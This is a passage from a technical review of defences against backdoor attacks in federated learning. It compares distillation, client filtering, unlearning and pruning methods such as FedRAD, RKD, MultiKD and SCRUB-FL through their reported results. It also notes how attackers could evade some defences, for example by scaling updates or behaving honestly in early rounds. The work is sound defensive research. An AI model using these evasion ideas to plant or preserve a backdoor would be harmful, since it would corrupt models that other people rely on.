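FedRAD also uses the median to choose a better starting point for the student. The server counts how often each client's logit is the median. With ten classes and 10,000 images, it finds 100,000 medians per round. Dividing the counts by their total gives each client a score $s_k$, and the student starts from

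$$w = \frac{\sum_k n_k s_k\, w_{t+1}^k}{\sum_k n_k s_k},$$

where $n_k$ is again the reported dataset size. A client whose logits are usually extreme gets a score near zero and almost disappears from the average. In the example, however, the backdoored client E supplies both medians and the honest clients none. Over many images its score would probably be close to theirs, and it could be higher than that of an honest client with an unusual mix of classes.

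### What FedRAD's digit tests measured

Sturluson and colleagues tested these ideas on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 30 clients, ten of them malicious. The server had unlabelled digits from the same collection. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients changed all their labels to 0 before training. In the noise attack, they added large random numbers to their models' parameters. The table gives the share of test digits that the global model misclassified after 30 rounds, averaged over five runs.

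| Method | No attack, IID | Label flipping, IID | Label flipping, α = 0.1 | Noise, IID | Noise, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5.2% | 17.3% | 38.1% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| FedDF | 5.4% | 65.2% | 61.5% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| FedDF with median logits | 5.5% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| FedRAD | 5.3% | 5.9% | 13.1% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

Under label flipping, FedDF did much worse than plain FedAvg, although its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 28.7 points for IID data). A third of the teachers predicted 0 with high confidence for every digit, and averaging the teachers' logits passed this error on to the student. Using the median instead removed most of the damage. At $\alpha = 0.1$, FedRAD's 13.1% under attack was not far above its 9.4% without one.

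Under the noise attack, the student's starting point mattered a lot. FedDF with median logits and FedRAD use the same kind of teacher, but only FedRAD gives the noisy models low scores before averaging the client models to form the student. FedRAD's error was 5.4%, compared with 81.0% for FedDF with median logits, which started from the ordinary average. Distillation did not repair that badly damaged student, even though the attackers had little influence on the teacher. A backdoored student differs because it works well on ordinary inputs, but distillation still has to remove the backdoor it starts with.

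The server's images also contributed to the result. When Sturluson and colleagues replaced them with random noise, FedRAD still defeated the noise attack, with an error of 5.3% on IID data. Under label flipping, however, its error was 90.2%, about the same as a model that always answers 0. Models with random parameters are easy to recognise on any input, but recognising models that have learned wrong labels seems to require realistic images.

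None of these attacks used a trigger. The label-flipping clients gave the wrong answer for almost every ordinary digit, which a median over ordinary inputs can detect. The drop from 65.2% to 5.9% is good evidence that FedRAD resists such attacks, but not that it resists backdoors.

### FedDF and FedRAD against triggers

Fang and Chen ran the missing test with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The server chose participants at random, so the number of attackers varied from round to round. Its unlabelled images came from the same dataset as the clients' images, which is about the best case for distillation. The data were moderately uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0.

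Without an attack, both methods cost a little accuracy:

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedDF | FedRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.70% | 70.03% | 68.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.80% | 37.03% | 35.89% |

Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. FedDF did not improve on FedAvg here, although it had in its original tests. Clients trained for only two passes over their data per round, and Lin and colleagues had found that FedDF benefits from much longer local training, which makes the client models more diverse.

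Fang and Chen tested their own backdoor attack, F3BA, and two earlier ones, DBA and Neurotoxin, against FedDF and FedRAD. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded against both methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, F3BA succeeded again, but the attack success rates of DBA and Neurotoxin soon fell as training continued.

Distillation probably did not cause that decline. DBA also failed on Tiny-ImageNet under plain FedAvg, with no defence, when Fang and Chen used the same random selection of clients. Neurotoxin also failed there under several unrelated defences. The most likely explanation, which Fang and Chen give, is that the honest clients' updates eventually outweighed the malicious ones. CIFAR-10 is therefore the more informative test of distillation against the two earlier attacks, and distillation did not stop them there.

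F3BA's success is harder to interpret because the attack optimises its trigger. Part of its ASR may come from weaknesses that a clean model also has, and no amount of distillation on clean images would be expected to remove those. DBA and Neurotoxin succeed on CIFAR-10 without relying on trigger optimisation, so their results are clearer evidence that a backdoor survives both the mean and the median teacher.

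### Choosing the teachers before distilling

Malicious models may act as normal teachers, so a server can try to exclude them before it distils. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RKD, which compares the models' parameters rather than their predictions.

The server first computes the cosine similarity between each client model and the global model that the client started from:

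$$s_k = \frac{w_{t+1}^k\cdot w_t}{\lVert w_{t+1}^k\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert} .$$

RKD then groups these similarities with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves isolated values outside them. It accepts the clients in the cluster with the highest average similarity and treats all others as malicious.

Reducing each model to one number makes the clustering fast but loses information. Suppose the global model is (10, 0), an honest update is (0, 1) and a malicious update is (0, −1). The client models are then (10, 1) and (10, −1), and both have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the global model. Clustering on this number cannot separate them, even though their updates point in opposite directions. FLTrust avoids this problem by comparing the updates instead, but it needs clean data.

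RKD's next step can catch some of what the clustering misses. For every parameter, the server takes the median over the accepted models. It then measures how far each model is from this median model, adding up the absolute differences over all parameters, and keeps the models whose distance is at most

$$\mu_d + c\,\sigma_d ,$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances and $c$ is a constant that sets how strict the selection is. The average of the remaining models is the student's starting point, and the same models are the teachers. Distillation then works much as in FedDF, with two refinements. RKD divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, which makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme when it is above one. It also averages the student's parameters over the course of training.

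Clients that RKD has classed as malicious do not receive the new global model and continue from their own local model until the server accepts them again. This stops an attacker from adapting to the latest global model, but it may also make early mistakes last. An honest client with unusual data could stay excluded, because training on its own could move its model further from the global one, which would lower its similarity in the next round. A variant instead sends excluded clients the global model with a very small amount of noise, so that they cannot tell they have been excluded. This variant had almost the same average accuracy.

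Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD with 30 clients and made 20%, 40% or 60% of them malicious. Each malicious client put triggers on half of its local data. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits).

| Attack | Datasets | Dirichlet α |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 |
| F3BA | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.5 |
| DBA | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.9 |
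| ADBA, meant to survive distillation | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 |
| TSBA | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.5 |

They report that RKD did better than the alternatives, including FedDF, FedRAD and the filter FLAME, against all five attacks. They claim that overall it kept the ASR below 17% and accuracy above 80%. They also measured ASRs close to zero when nobody attacked, so their ASRs don't have the 10% floor that comes from counting images already in the target class, and an ASR approaching 17% would mean that some of the backdoor remained.

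The claim is notable because it covers cases where most clients are malicious, in which a median over all clients would normally fail. It is not directly comparable with the ASRs of 13.66% to 35.51% that Fenaux and colleagues measured for fine-tuning combined with a filter, because they assumed a much stronger attacker. Alharbi and colleagues' attackers could not see other clients' updates, and none of the five attacks was designed against RKD.

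In RKD, the server also held a large sample of unlabelled images from the clients' own task. The sample amounted to 16% of the training data, which would be 8,000 images for CIFAR-10, more than three times the 2,500 labelled images that NAD used. Most servers could expect to have much less.

### How much of RKD's protection comes from distillation

Alharbi and colleagues removed parts of RKD one at a time to find out which ones matter. With distillation alone, without clustering or selection near the median, the method did reasonably well when 20% of the clients ran DBA, but it protected much less at 40% and failed badly when 60% ran F3BA. With clustering but not selection, it worked at 20%, did noticeably worse at 40%, and left a higher ASR than the full method at 60%.

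Removing only the distillation left the ASR low but lowered accuracy by about 20% compared with the full method. So in RKD, the filter provides most of the protection, and distillation mainly restores accuracy that filtering and averaging lose on uneven data. This fits the gradient argument, since distillation on clean images corrects mistakes on those images.

Distillation alone did reasonably well with 20% malicious clients, which seems to conflict with Fang and Chen's finding that DBA succeeded against FedDF at the same share. However, the set-ups differ in several ways. For CIFAR-10, Fang and Chen used a small network with two convolutional layers, and Alharbi and colleagues used the much larger ResNet-18. RKD without its filter also keeps its refinements to distillation, so it is not quite the same method as FedDF. Neither study shows which difference matters.

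The clustering depends on a setting that deserves more attention than it gets. HDBSCAN needs a minimum cluster size, and RKD sets it in round $r$ to

$$Q = \max\big(2,\ \lceil 0.2N - r\rceil\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of clients. Alharbi and colleagues compared this rule with fixed values under the A3FL attack. A fixed value of 2 left a high ASR because malicious clients could form a small cluster of their own, and a fixed value of 20 excluded many honest clients. With 30 clients, though, the rule gives 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the first four rounds and 2 in every round after that. The adjustable setting is therefore identical to the fixed value of 2 for almost the whole of training. If it really does much better, the first four rounds must largely decide which clients RKD accepts, perhaps because excluded clients stop receiving the global model. An attacker who behaved honestly at first and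 only later started to plant a backdoor would be an obvious test of this.

Very uneven data also make it harder to compare RKD with other methods. At $\alpha = 0.1$, several of the alternatives had a low ASR only because their models had collapsed and no longer worked on ordinary inputs. Alharbi and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that RKD kept learning in the same conditions.

Choosing fewer teachers may also save time. RKD's defence step took 42 seconds, compared with 142 for FedDF. Alharbi and colleagues attribute RKD's speed to clustering single numbers instead of whole models. But FedDF does no clustering, so most of the difference probably comes from running fewer models during distillation or training the student for fewer steps.

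### Matching attention as well as predictions

Comparing the models' internal activity can also strengthen distillation. NAD does this for a single model with attention maps, and *BadCleaner* (2024) extends the idea to several teachers in federated learning. The server uses a small amount of unlabelled clean data to distil from the client models and transfer their attention to the global model. This aims to draw the global model's attention away from the trigger region. *BadCleaner* reports that the method reduces the success of state-of-the-art attacks without any loss of performance. *DSBP* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also distils from several teachers and describes its method as data-free.

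Clean images, however, have no trigger region. Matching attention maps gives the student more information than matching final predictions, because it compares the models at many positions and in several layers, but it does not solve the problem of dormant neurons. An attention map is a sum of squared activations, so its derivative with respect to one activation $F_i$ is $2F_i$. If a channel stays at exactly zero on clean images, this derivative is zero, and the attention loss, like the KL loss, does not directly change the channel. Attention transfer can therefore act directly only on parts of a backdoor that are at least weakly active on clean images. Removing the rest depends on side effects of changes elsewhere in the network. The teachers are also no cleaner than FedDF's, since the client models may all have started the round with the backdoor.

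*MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to graph classification. Each input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and a trigger is typically a small pattern of extra nodes and edges. MultiKD uses the FedAvg average as the student and all the selected clients' models as teachers. It does not try to identify malicious teachers, because backdoored models generally behave normally on clean inputs and so can still teach the main task. The same behaviour hides a backdoored client from FedRAD's median.

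MultiKD's attention map gives each node a value, computed by adding up the squares of its activations. The server subtracts the mean from each map and divides by the standard deviation. The attention loss for one layer is the average squared distance between the student's map $\hat A_S$ and the teachers' maps $\hat A_k$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \hat A_S - \hat A_k\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

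The mean of the teachers' maps, not their median, minimises this loss. But the rescaling gives all the maps nearly the same length, so a malicious client cannot dominate the mean with very large values, as it could with logits.

A further loss compares how the layers relate to each other. For every pair of layers $i$ and $j$, the server computes the cosine similarity $R_{ij}$ between their attention maps, and it penalises differences between the student's table of similarities and each teacher's. The total loss is

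$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{rel}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{rel}}$ is the loss for these relations and $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on correct labels.

Unlike BadCleaner, MultiKD needs labelled clean data, as NAD does. The server received very little of it (5% of the test set, which is 1% of all the graphs), but the results still can't be used to judge what distillation achieves without labels.

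Those results look strong. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on four datasets, with ten clients, five of them selected in each round. On a set of protein graphs, the ASR of the strongest attack fell from 82.33% to 0.54%, while accuracy fell from 72.86% to 69.39%. They claim an ASR of at most 8% and an accuracy loss of at most 5% overall, but their figures slightly exceed both limits. One attack on chemical compounds still had an ASR of 8.60%. With non-IID clients, one attack still had an ASR of 9.69%, and accuracy under another fell from 65.72% to 59.46%.

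Some of MultiKD's ASRs are surprisingly low given its accuracy. For one attack on NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds with two classes, it had an ASR of 0.11% and an accuracy of 69.39%. A model that misclassifies three in ten compounds would normally put many from the other class into the target class, with or without a trigger. Either nearly all of MultiKD's mistakes went in the opposite direction, or the trigger now pushed predictions away from the attacker's class. In both cases, the ASR of an unattacked model would be a more useful baseline than zero.

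Zhang and colleagues also tested the two internal losses separately:

| Loss used | NCI1 | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 25.62% | 42.62% | 34.57% |
| Relations between layers only | 17.70% | 14.12% | 15.26% |
| Both | 1.85% | 0.54% | 6.84% |

The figures are ASRs, and PROTEINS and DD are two sets of protein graphs. With attention matching alone, the attack still worked on at least a quarter of the triggered graphs, even though the server had correct labels. This suggests that attention transfer needs to be combined with another source of information, though it does not refute BadCleaner's claim, because graph networks differ from image classifiers.

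## Removing suspect weights first and repairing the model by distillation

To damage the backdoor before distillation, a server can copy the global model and delete or overwrite the weights most likely to carry the backdoor. It then trains the damaged copy to reproduce the original model's outputs on inputs without triggers. The original model can serve as the teacher despite its backdoor because it still classifies those inputs correctly.

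FedDF's student starts with the backdoor and already matches its teachers' outputs on most clean images, so distillation has little to correct. Removing suspect weights first makes the student misclassify many clean images. Distillation then rebuilds the connections needed to classify them, but nothing in the loss encourages rebuilding connections that only the trigger activates.

This works only if removing weights has broken that connection. If the server removes too little, neurons that stay inactive on clean images keep their weights, and the backdoor survives. If it removes too much, the student has to relearn most of the task from a small set of images and loses accuracy. The main difficulty is choosing which weights to remove.

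### Subtracting the attacker's updates

Federated unlearning removes a client's contribution from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2023), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, applied this idea to backdoors, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested it more widely in a longer paper with the same title. Their server keeps a running total of each client's updates. Once it learns that client $a$ was malicious, it subtracts that client's share from the final model $w_R$:

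$$w' = w_R - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{R-1}\big(w_{t+1}^a - w_t\big),$$

where $R$ is the number of rounds and all $K$ clients take part in each round with equal weight. The formula treats the attacker as a client that was always present but never changed anything. Leaving the attacker out of the average altogether would multiply the other clients' updates by $K/(K-1)$, which adds to the error when there are few clients.

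The subtraction is exact only if the honest clients did not react to the attack. Suppose again that one client in ten returns 0.90 for a parameter that starts at 0.50. If the honest clients keep whatever value they receive, the parameter reaches 0.76 after ten rounds. A tenth of the sum of the attacker's updates is 0.26, so subtracting it restores 0.50. If the honest clients instead return 0.50 every time, the parameter stays at 0.54 from the first round on. The attacker's updates add up to 0.40 + 9 × 0.36 = 3.64, and subtracting a tenth of this gives 0.176. The result is too low because the honest clients' corrections are still in the model.

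The second case shows a gap in Wu and colleagues' argument that subtraction guarantees a clean model because only the attacker's updates introduced the backdoor. The honest updates were responses to a backdoored model, so they no longer fit once the attacker's part is gone. In this case the error moves the parameter away from the attacker's value, which probably helps against the backdoor but harms the main task.

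Distillation repairs that harm. The old global model is the teacher, the model after subtraction is the student, and the loss is the same KL divergence as in FedDF. In the tests, one of ten clients was malicious from the first round and taught the model to misclassify one class, for example trucks as cars, when the trigger was present. The server had as many unlabelled examples as one client had data, drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data.

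| Dataset and network | Measure | Backdoored model | After subtraction | After distillation | Retrained without the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Accuracy | 98.9% | 93.6% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| | ASR | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG9 | Accuracy | 92.1% | 25.9% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| | ASR | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Accuracy | 84.1% | 32.9% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
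| | ASR | 96.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | Accuracy | 78.8% | 37.3% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| | ASR | 86.9% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), AlexNet | Accuracy | 99.7% | 11.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| | ASR | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB), DistilBERT | Accuracy | 92.4% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| | ASR | 100% | 5.6% | 7.5% | 8.9% |

Where subtraction leaves accuracy at 11% to 37%, an attack success rate (ASR) of zero is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a model that damaged fails at nearly everything, including the attacker's task. The ASR after distillation is better evidence. It rises slightly on CIFAR-10, but a model retrained without the attacker has an ASR at least as high, so the remaining errors are probably ordinary confusion between trucks and cars. The ASR of 7.5% on the film reviews probably reflects ordinary mistakes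 too, because it is close to the model's normal error rate.

Two other tests show that both steps matter. When the honest clients simply continued training the backdoored VGG16 model, its ASR only fell from 96.2% to 94.3%. When the server skipped subtraction and distilled into a network with random weights, accuracy was 78.6% instead of 84.8%. For MobileNet, the random start gave 68.4% accuracy and an ASR of 14.7%, which shows the effect of removing too much. The higher ASR does not necessarily indicate a backdoor, since a less accurate model also mistakes more trucks for cars.

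Labels add little to the repair. After subtraction, Wu and colleagues also had the honest clients continue training on their own labelled data, with results similar to distillation's. For VGG16, accuracy was 84.3% and the ASR was 0.6%.

### What the server must know about the attacker

The method needs a record of past updates and the identity of the attacker. *Federated Unlearning* (2024), a survey, lists the need to store the full history of updates and to identify which client sent each one as drawbacks. A running total of each client's updates is enough, but the server has to keep one for every client because it can't tell in advance which will turn out to be malicious. For a million phones and a network the size of ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters), the totals would take up roughly 45 terabytes. The method also rules out secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the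 server.

Identifying the malicious clients is the harder requirement. Wu and colleagues told the server which clients were malicious and left detection to other methods, which can be unreliable. FLAME, for example, had a low detection rate in the BackFed tests. Detection is somewhat easier for unlearning than for filtering, because the server can use evidence from many rounds and needs to recognise each malicious client only once. But if the server misses some of them, the backdoor can still work.

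Wu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with DBA, in which four attackers each trained on one piece of a larger trigger. After the server unlearned one attacker, that attacker's piece stopped working, but the complete trigger still worked even after distillation. The server had to unlearn at least two attackers to stop it. In another test, the four attackers had separate triggers and target classes. Subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors intact, but distillation then reduced their success rates to a low level. Distillation can therefore remove backdoors from attackers the server hasn't identified, but the first test shows that the server can't rely on it to do so.

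The unlabelled data were less of a weak point. Wu and colleagues added the trigger to some of the MNIST images used for distillation, and the backdoor did not return as long as fewer than 10% of the images contained it. The ASR also stayed below 0.2% when client data were uneven, with Dirichlet parameters from 0.1 to 1.0. Both results come from MNIST, the easiest dataset in the study.

The comparison with other defences needs more caution. On CIFAR-10, NAD lowered the ASR by 70.1 points and accuracy by 14.4, whereas unlearning lowered the ASR by 94.0 points and slightly raised accuracy. NAD had labels but, unlike unlearning, was not given the attacker's identity or that client's updates to subtract. This information may well help more than the labels.

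Later unlearning methods need less storage but still require knowing which clients are malicious. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) uses only the client models from the last round. It zeroes the large weights on which malicious and honest clients differ most, then restores accuracy with a few more training rounds. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attackers' last ten updates. It reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 88.2% to 1.3%, with accuracy close to that of a retrained model, but it needs a small clean dataset and further training by honest clients. *FedQUIT* (2024) avoids stored updates and public data by distilling on the departing client's own device, so it suits a client that asks to have its data unlearned but not an attacker who refuses to cooperate.

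### Randomising weights when the attacker is unknown

Pang and colleagues do without any information about the attacker. Their method works on a single backdoored model, so a server could apply it to the global model without client models or stored updates. It replaces some of the weights in each layer $l$ with random ones:

$$w_l^{S} = (1-m_l)\odot w_l + m_l\odot r_l .$$

Here $w_l$ are the old weights, $r_l$ are new random weights, and $m_l$ is a random mask of zeros and ones. The masks replace 1% of the weights in the first layer and 27% in each of the last two blocks of ResNet-18. Later layers contain most of the weights, so this amounts to about a fifth of the network. The server then distils from the old model for 100 passes over its unlabelled images.

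The replaced weights are suspect only because of the layer they are in. Replacing some at random may still help because it can activate dormant neurons. If a neuron's input is −3 on clean images, changing a quarter of its incoming weights may make it active on some of them, and distillation can then adjust it. This explanation fits the gradient argument, but Pang and colleagues did not test it directly.

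They replace more weights in later layers because changing the early ones destroys features that all classes share. Replacing mostly early-layer weights lowered average accuracy to 86.30%, compared with 91.59% for their chosen scheme. However, replacing about 20% of the weights in every layer worked almost as well as the chosen scheme, with 91.39% accuracy and an ASR of 3.87%, compared with 3.74%.

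Besides fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, the main comparison covers three other defences that use labelled data. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) searches for a cleaner model on a path between the backdoored model and a fine-tuned copy. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that have an unusually large effect on the output when disturbed, and I-BAU trains the model to resist perturbations that act like triggers. Pang and colleagues set aside 5,000 images for defence but gave each method in this comparison 2,500. The figures are averages over six attacks, with 14 backdoored models for each attack.

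| Defence | Labels | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.18% | 92.74% | 97.48% | 97.91% |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 21.31% | 91.98% | 54.87% | 99.81% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 22.55% | 92.25% | 51.82% | 99.72% |
| NAD | Yes | 11.26% | 91.82% | 31.83% | 99.83% |
| MCR | Yes | 3.04% | 87.69% | 27.19% | 99.68% |
| ANP | Yes | 1.56% | 90.14% | 16.29% | 95.84% |
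| I-BAU | Yes | 10.47% | 91.19% | 5.27% | 99.75% |
| Randomising and distilling | No | 3.74% | 91.59% | 0.54% | 97.05% |

On CIFAR-10, the two defences using labelled data that had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the method without labels both lost more accuracy. On GTSRB, the method without labels had the lowest ASR but slightly reduced accuracy, while most defences using labelled data raised accuracy to almost 100%. A student trained without labels mostly copies the old model's mistakes, which training with labels can correct.

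On CIFAR-10, the method improved on NAD most against the clean-label attack, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.81% compared with NAD's 52.74%. Its weakest result was an ASR of 9.86% against WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Doubling the number of unlabelled images improved accuracy but raised the ASR against WaNet to 16.67%.

The comparison reverses when the model is more heavily poisoned. When Pang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned training images from 10% to 20% for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, their method left an ASR of 19.3%, compared with 1.6% for NAD and 2.0% for I-BAU. They suggest that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the attacker's class even on clean images, and that the student inherits this bias. If so, distillation can harm the student even when the inputs are clean, and training on correct labels offers protection that the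 teacher's outputs can't.

Images from another distribution also weaken the protection. For each source of images, the next table shows the average result over the six attacks on CIFAR-10 models, along with the worst attack.

| Unlabelled images | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 3.74% | 9.86% (WaNet) | 91.59% |
| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.71% | 22.60% (WaNet) | 91.99% |
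| 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 61.75% (Blended) | 91.06% |
| 2,500 traffic signs from GTSRB | 17.99% | 83.89% (WaNet) | 82.59% |

With Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy hardly changes, yet the Blended attack, which adds faint random noise to the whole image, still works most of the time, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. For the same number of images, a wider range of classes tended to lower the ASR. Adding images from the same source did not always help, and it raised the ASR for Blended, WaNet and a sinusoidal stripe pattern. Pang and colleagues suspect that some web photos contain light noise similar to these triggers. Even so, the average ASR with Tiny-ImageNet was below that of labelled fine-tuning, at 21.31%.

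All these models came from ordinary training on one poisoned dataset. A federated attacker can also scale updates, which defeated fine-tuning by itself in tests by Fenaux and colleagues. Scaling could also defeat the methods here, so their results on single models can't safely be assumed to hold for a global model under active attack.

The server can also choose what to prune from the weights alone, without any images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a channel that detects a small trigger must react strongly to small changes in its input. They estimate the strongest possible reaction from the size of each channel's weights (the spectral norm) and prune channels whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations. On CIFAR-10 with $u=3$, this reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from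 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points, while NAD with 500 labelled images left an ASR of 4.30%. The method needs no data once $u$ is fixed, but the best value varies by network. It was about 9 for VGG-16, while 3 to 4 generally worked for the others. If $u$ is too low, pruning ruins the model, and a server without clean data can't measure the damage. The experiments again used single models, and a federated attacker who knew the pruning rule could try to keep the relevant weights small during training.

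### SCRUB-FL and its clean reference images

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, damage and repair the model at the same time. They change how it responds to suspicious inputs instead of deleting weights. In each round, every client searches its own data for images with unusual internal activations and trains a small generator to imitate them. The server averages the generators' parameters, as it does with the classifiers. After the last round it generates 1,000 images and trains the global model with the loss

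$$\mathcal L = 3\,\mathcal L_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal L_{\text{preserve}} .$$

The first term pushes the model towards giving every class equal probability on generated images, so that a trigger no longer leads to the attacker's class. The second term keeps ordinary predictions correct, using a classification loss on clean reference images with their true labels. Distillation from the old model would not need those labels.

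SCRUB-FL belongs with the defences that have a small clean validation set, although Wehbi and colleagues describe the server's data inconsistently. Their threat model mentions a small labelled clean proxy dataset in a list of things the server lacks, but the wording could also mean that the server has one. The stated goal of the defence then rules out clean data on the server. In the experiments, however, the server uses 500 clean reference inputs from the test set, and the loss requires their labels. Wehbi and colleagues also name reducing the reliance on such samples as future work.

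The 500 images came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which may have inflated the measured accuracy, but only slightly. If they stayed in the test set, they made up 5% of it, and memorising all of them would raise an accuracy of about 78% by roughly one point, which is too little to explain the results on its own.

Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 clients with $\alpha=0.5$ and made 20% to 40% of them malicious. On average, SCRUB-FL reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.39% to 4.04% and accuracy from 81.67% to 77.88%. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 99.08% to 3.88% and accuracy from 96.18% to 91.23%. Fine-pruning also had a fairly low ASR on GTSRB (9.78%), but its accuracy was only 42.43%. For single GTSRB models, Pang and colleagues measured 99.72% accuracy after fine-pruning. The settings differ, but a gap this large suggests that the fine-pruning baseline in the SCRUB-FL tests was poorly tuned.

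The attackers in these tests also poisoned only their data and otherwise followed the protocol, including the search for suspicious images and the training of the generator. An attacker who controls a client's software could send a useless generator or scale the client's update.

It is also unclear how much the generated images contribute. One of the two search methods splits each class into two clusters and always flags the smaller one, so honest clients flag images too. Because most clients are honest, the averaged generator may largely imitate unusual but clean images. Wehbi and colleagues removed each search method in turn but reported no test with the 500 labelled images alone, so ordinary fine-tuning on those images could account for part of the low ASR.

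## Replacing clean data with synthetic samples

A server without suitable images can generate them and use the results for distillation, fine-tuning or trigger inversion. It can get synthetic images in three ways:

- from a generator that somebody else trained on other data, as FedDF did in one of its tests
- by model inversion, which adjusts an input until the suspect model confidently assigns it to a chosen class
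- from a new generator that the server trains against the client models.

The last two methods can work with only the models, but those models may contain the backdoor, which can then appear in the synthetic images.

### Training a generator against the client models

*DENSE* (2021) is a method for federations in which clients send their models only once. The server trains a generator $G$, which turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $\hat x = G(z)$, and draws a random label $y$ for each image. It uses three losses to train $G$, and most generators of this kind use some version of them.

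The class-confidence loss rewards images that the clients together assign to class $y$. With $p(\hat x)$ for the softmax of the clients' average logits, as in FedDF, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y(\hat x).$$

This loss easily falls to almost zero, but the resulting images don't teach the student much.

The second loss uses batch normalisation. Batch-normalisation layers rescale a network's activations, and they store the mean and variance of each channel from training. These values summarise the client's data and reach the server as part of the model. The loss compares the stored values $\mu_{k,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{k,l}$ for client $k$ and layer $l$ with those of a batch of synthetic images:

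$$\mathcal L_{\text{BN}} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_l \Big(\lVert \mu_l(\hat x)-\mu_{k,l}\rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\sigma_{k,l}^2\rVert\Big).$$

The disagreement loss favours images that the clients and the global model classify differently:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{div}} = -\,\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat x)\,\|\,q_w(\hat x)\big),$$

where $\omega$ is 1 if their most likely classes differ and 0 otherwise. As in FedDF, the student learns little from images on which it already agrees with its teachers.

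The generator minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal L_{\text{BN}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{div}}$. After every 30 generator updates, the server makes new images and trains the global model to match the clients' average prediction on them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five clients and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 43.67% |
| FedDF | 53.56% |
| DENSE, class confidence only | 53.12% |
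| DENSE without disagreement | 59.18% |
| DENSE without batch-normalisation matching | 61.05% |
| DENSE, all three losses | 62.19% |

The synthetic images can be useful for distillation even though they look quite different from real CIFAR-10 pictures. The task gets harder with more clients, and accuracy was only 43.28% with 100 clients.

*Fine-tuning Global Model via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Non-IID Federated Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to an existing global model. Its method, FedFTG, trains a generator to increase disagreement between the global model and the client models, and trains the global model to reduce it.

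The DENSE experiments include no backdoored clients, and each loss would let such a client influence the images. Extreme logits can dominate the average, as they can in FedDF. A client reports its own batch-normalisation statistics, so an attacker can change them. The disagreement loss is probably the most dangerous, because adding a trigger is an easy way to make a backdoored teacher disagree with a clean student.

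### FRED: making synthetic images stable enough for existing defences

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, used model inversion to supply images to removal methods that normally need clean data. The simplest form of inversion optimises the pixels directly:

$$x_{\text{syn}} = \arg\min_x\ \ell(f_w(x), y).$$

For colour photographs this usually produces noise that the model classifies confidently but a person would not recognise. A better method, GMI, searches within a pretrained generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. GMI adjusts the generator's input $z$ instead of the pixels:

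$$z^* = \arg\min_z\ \ell(f_w(G(z)), y) - D(G(z)), \qquad x_{\text{syn}} = G(z^*).$$

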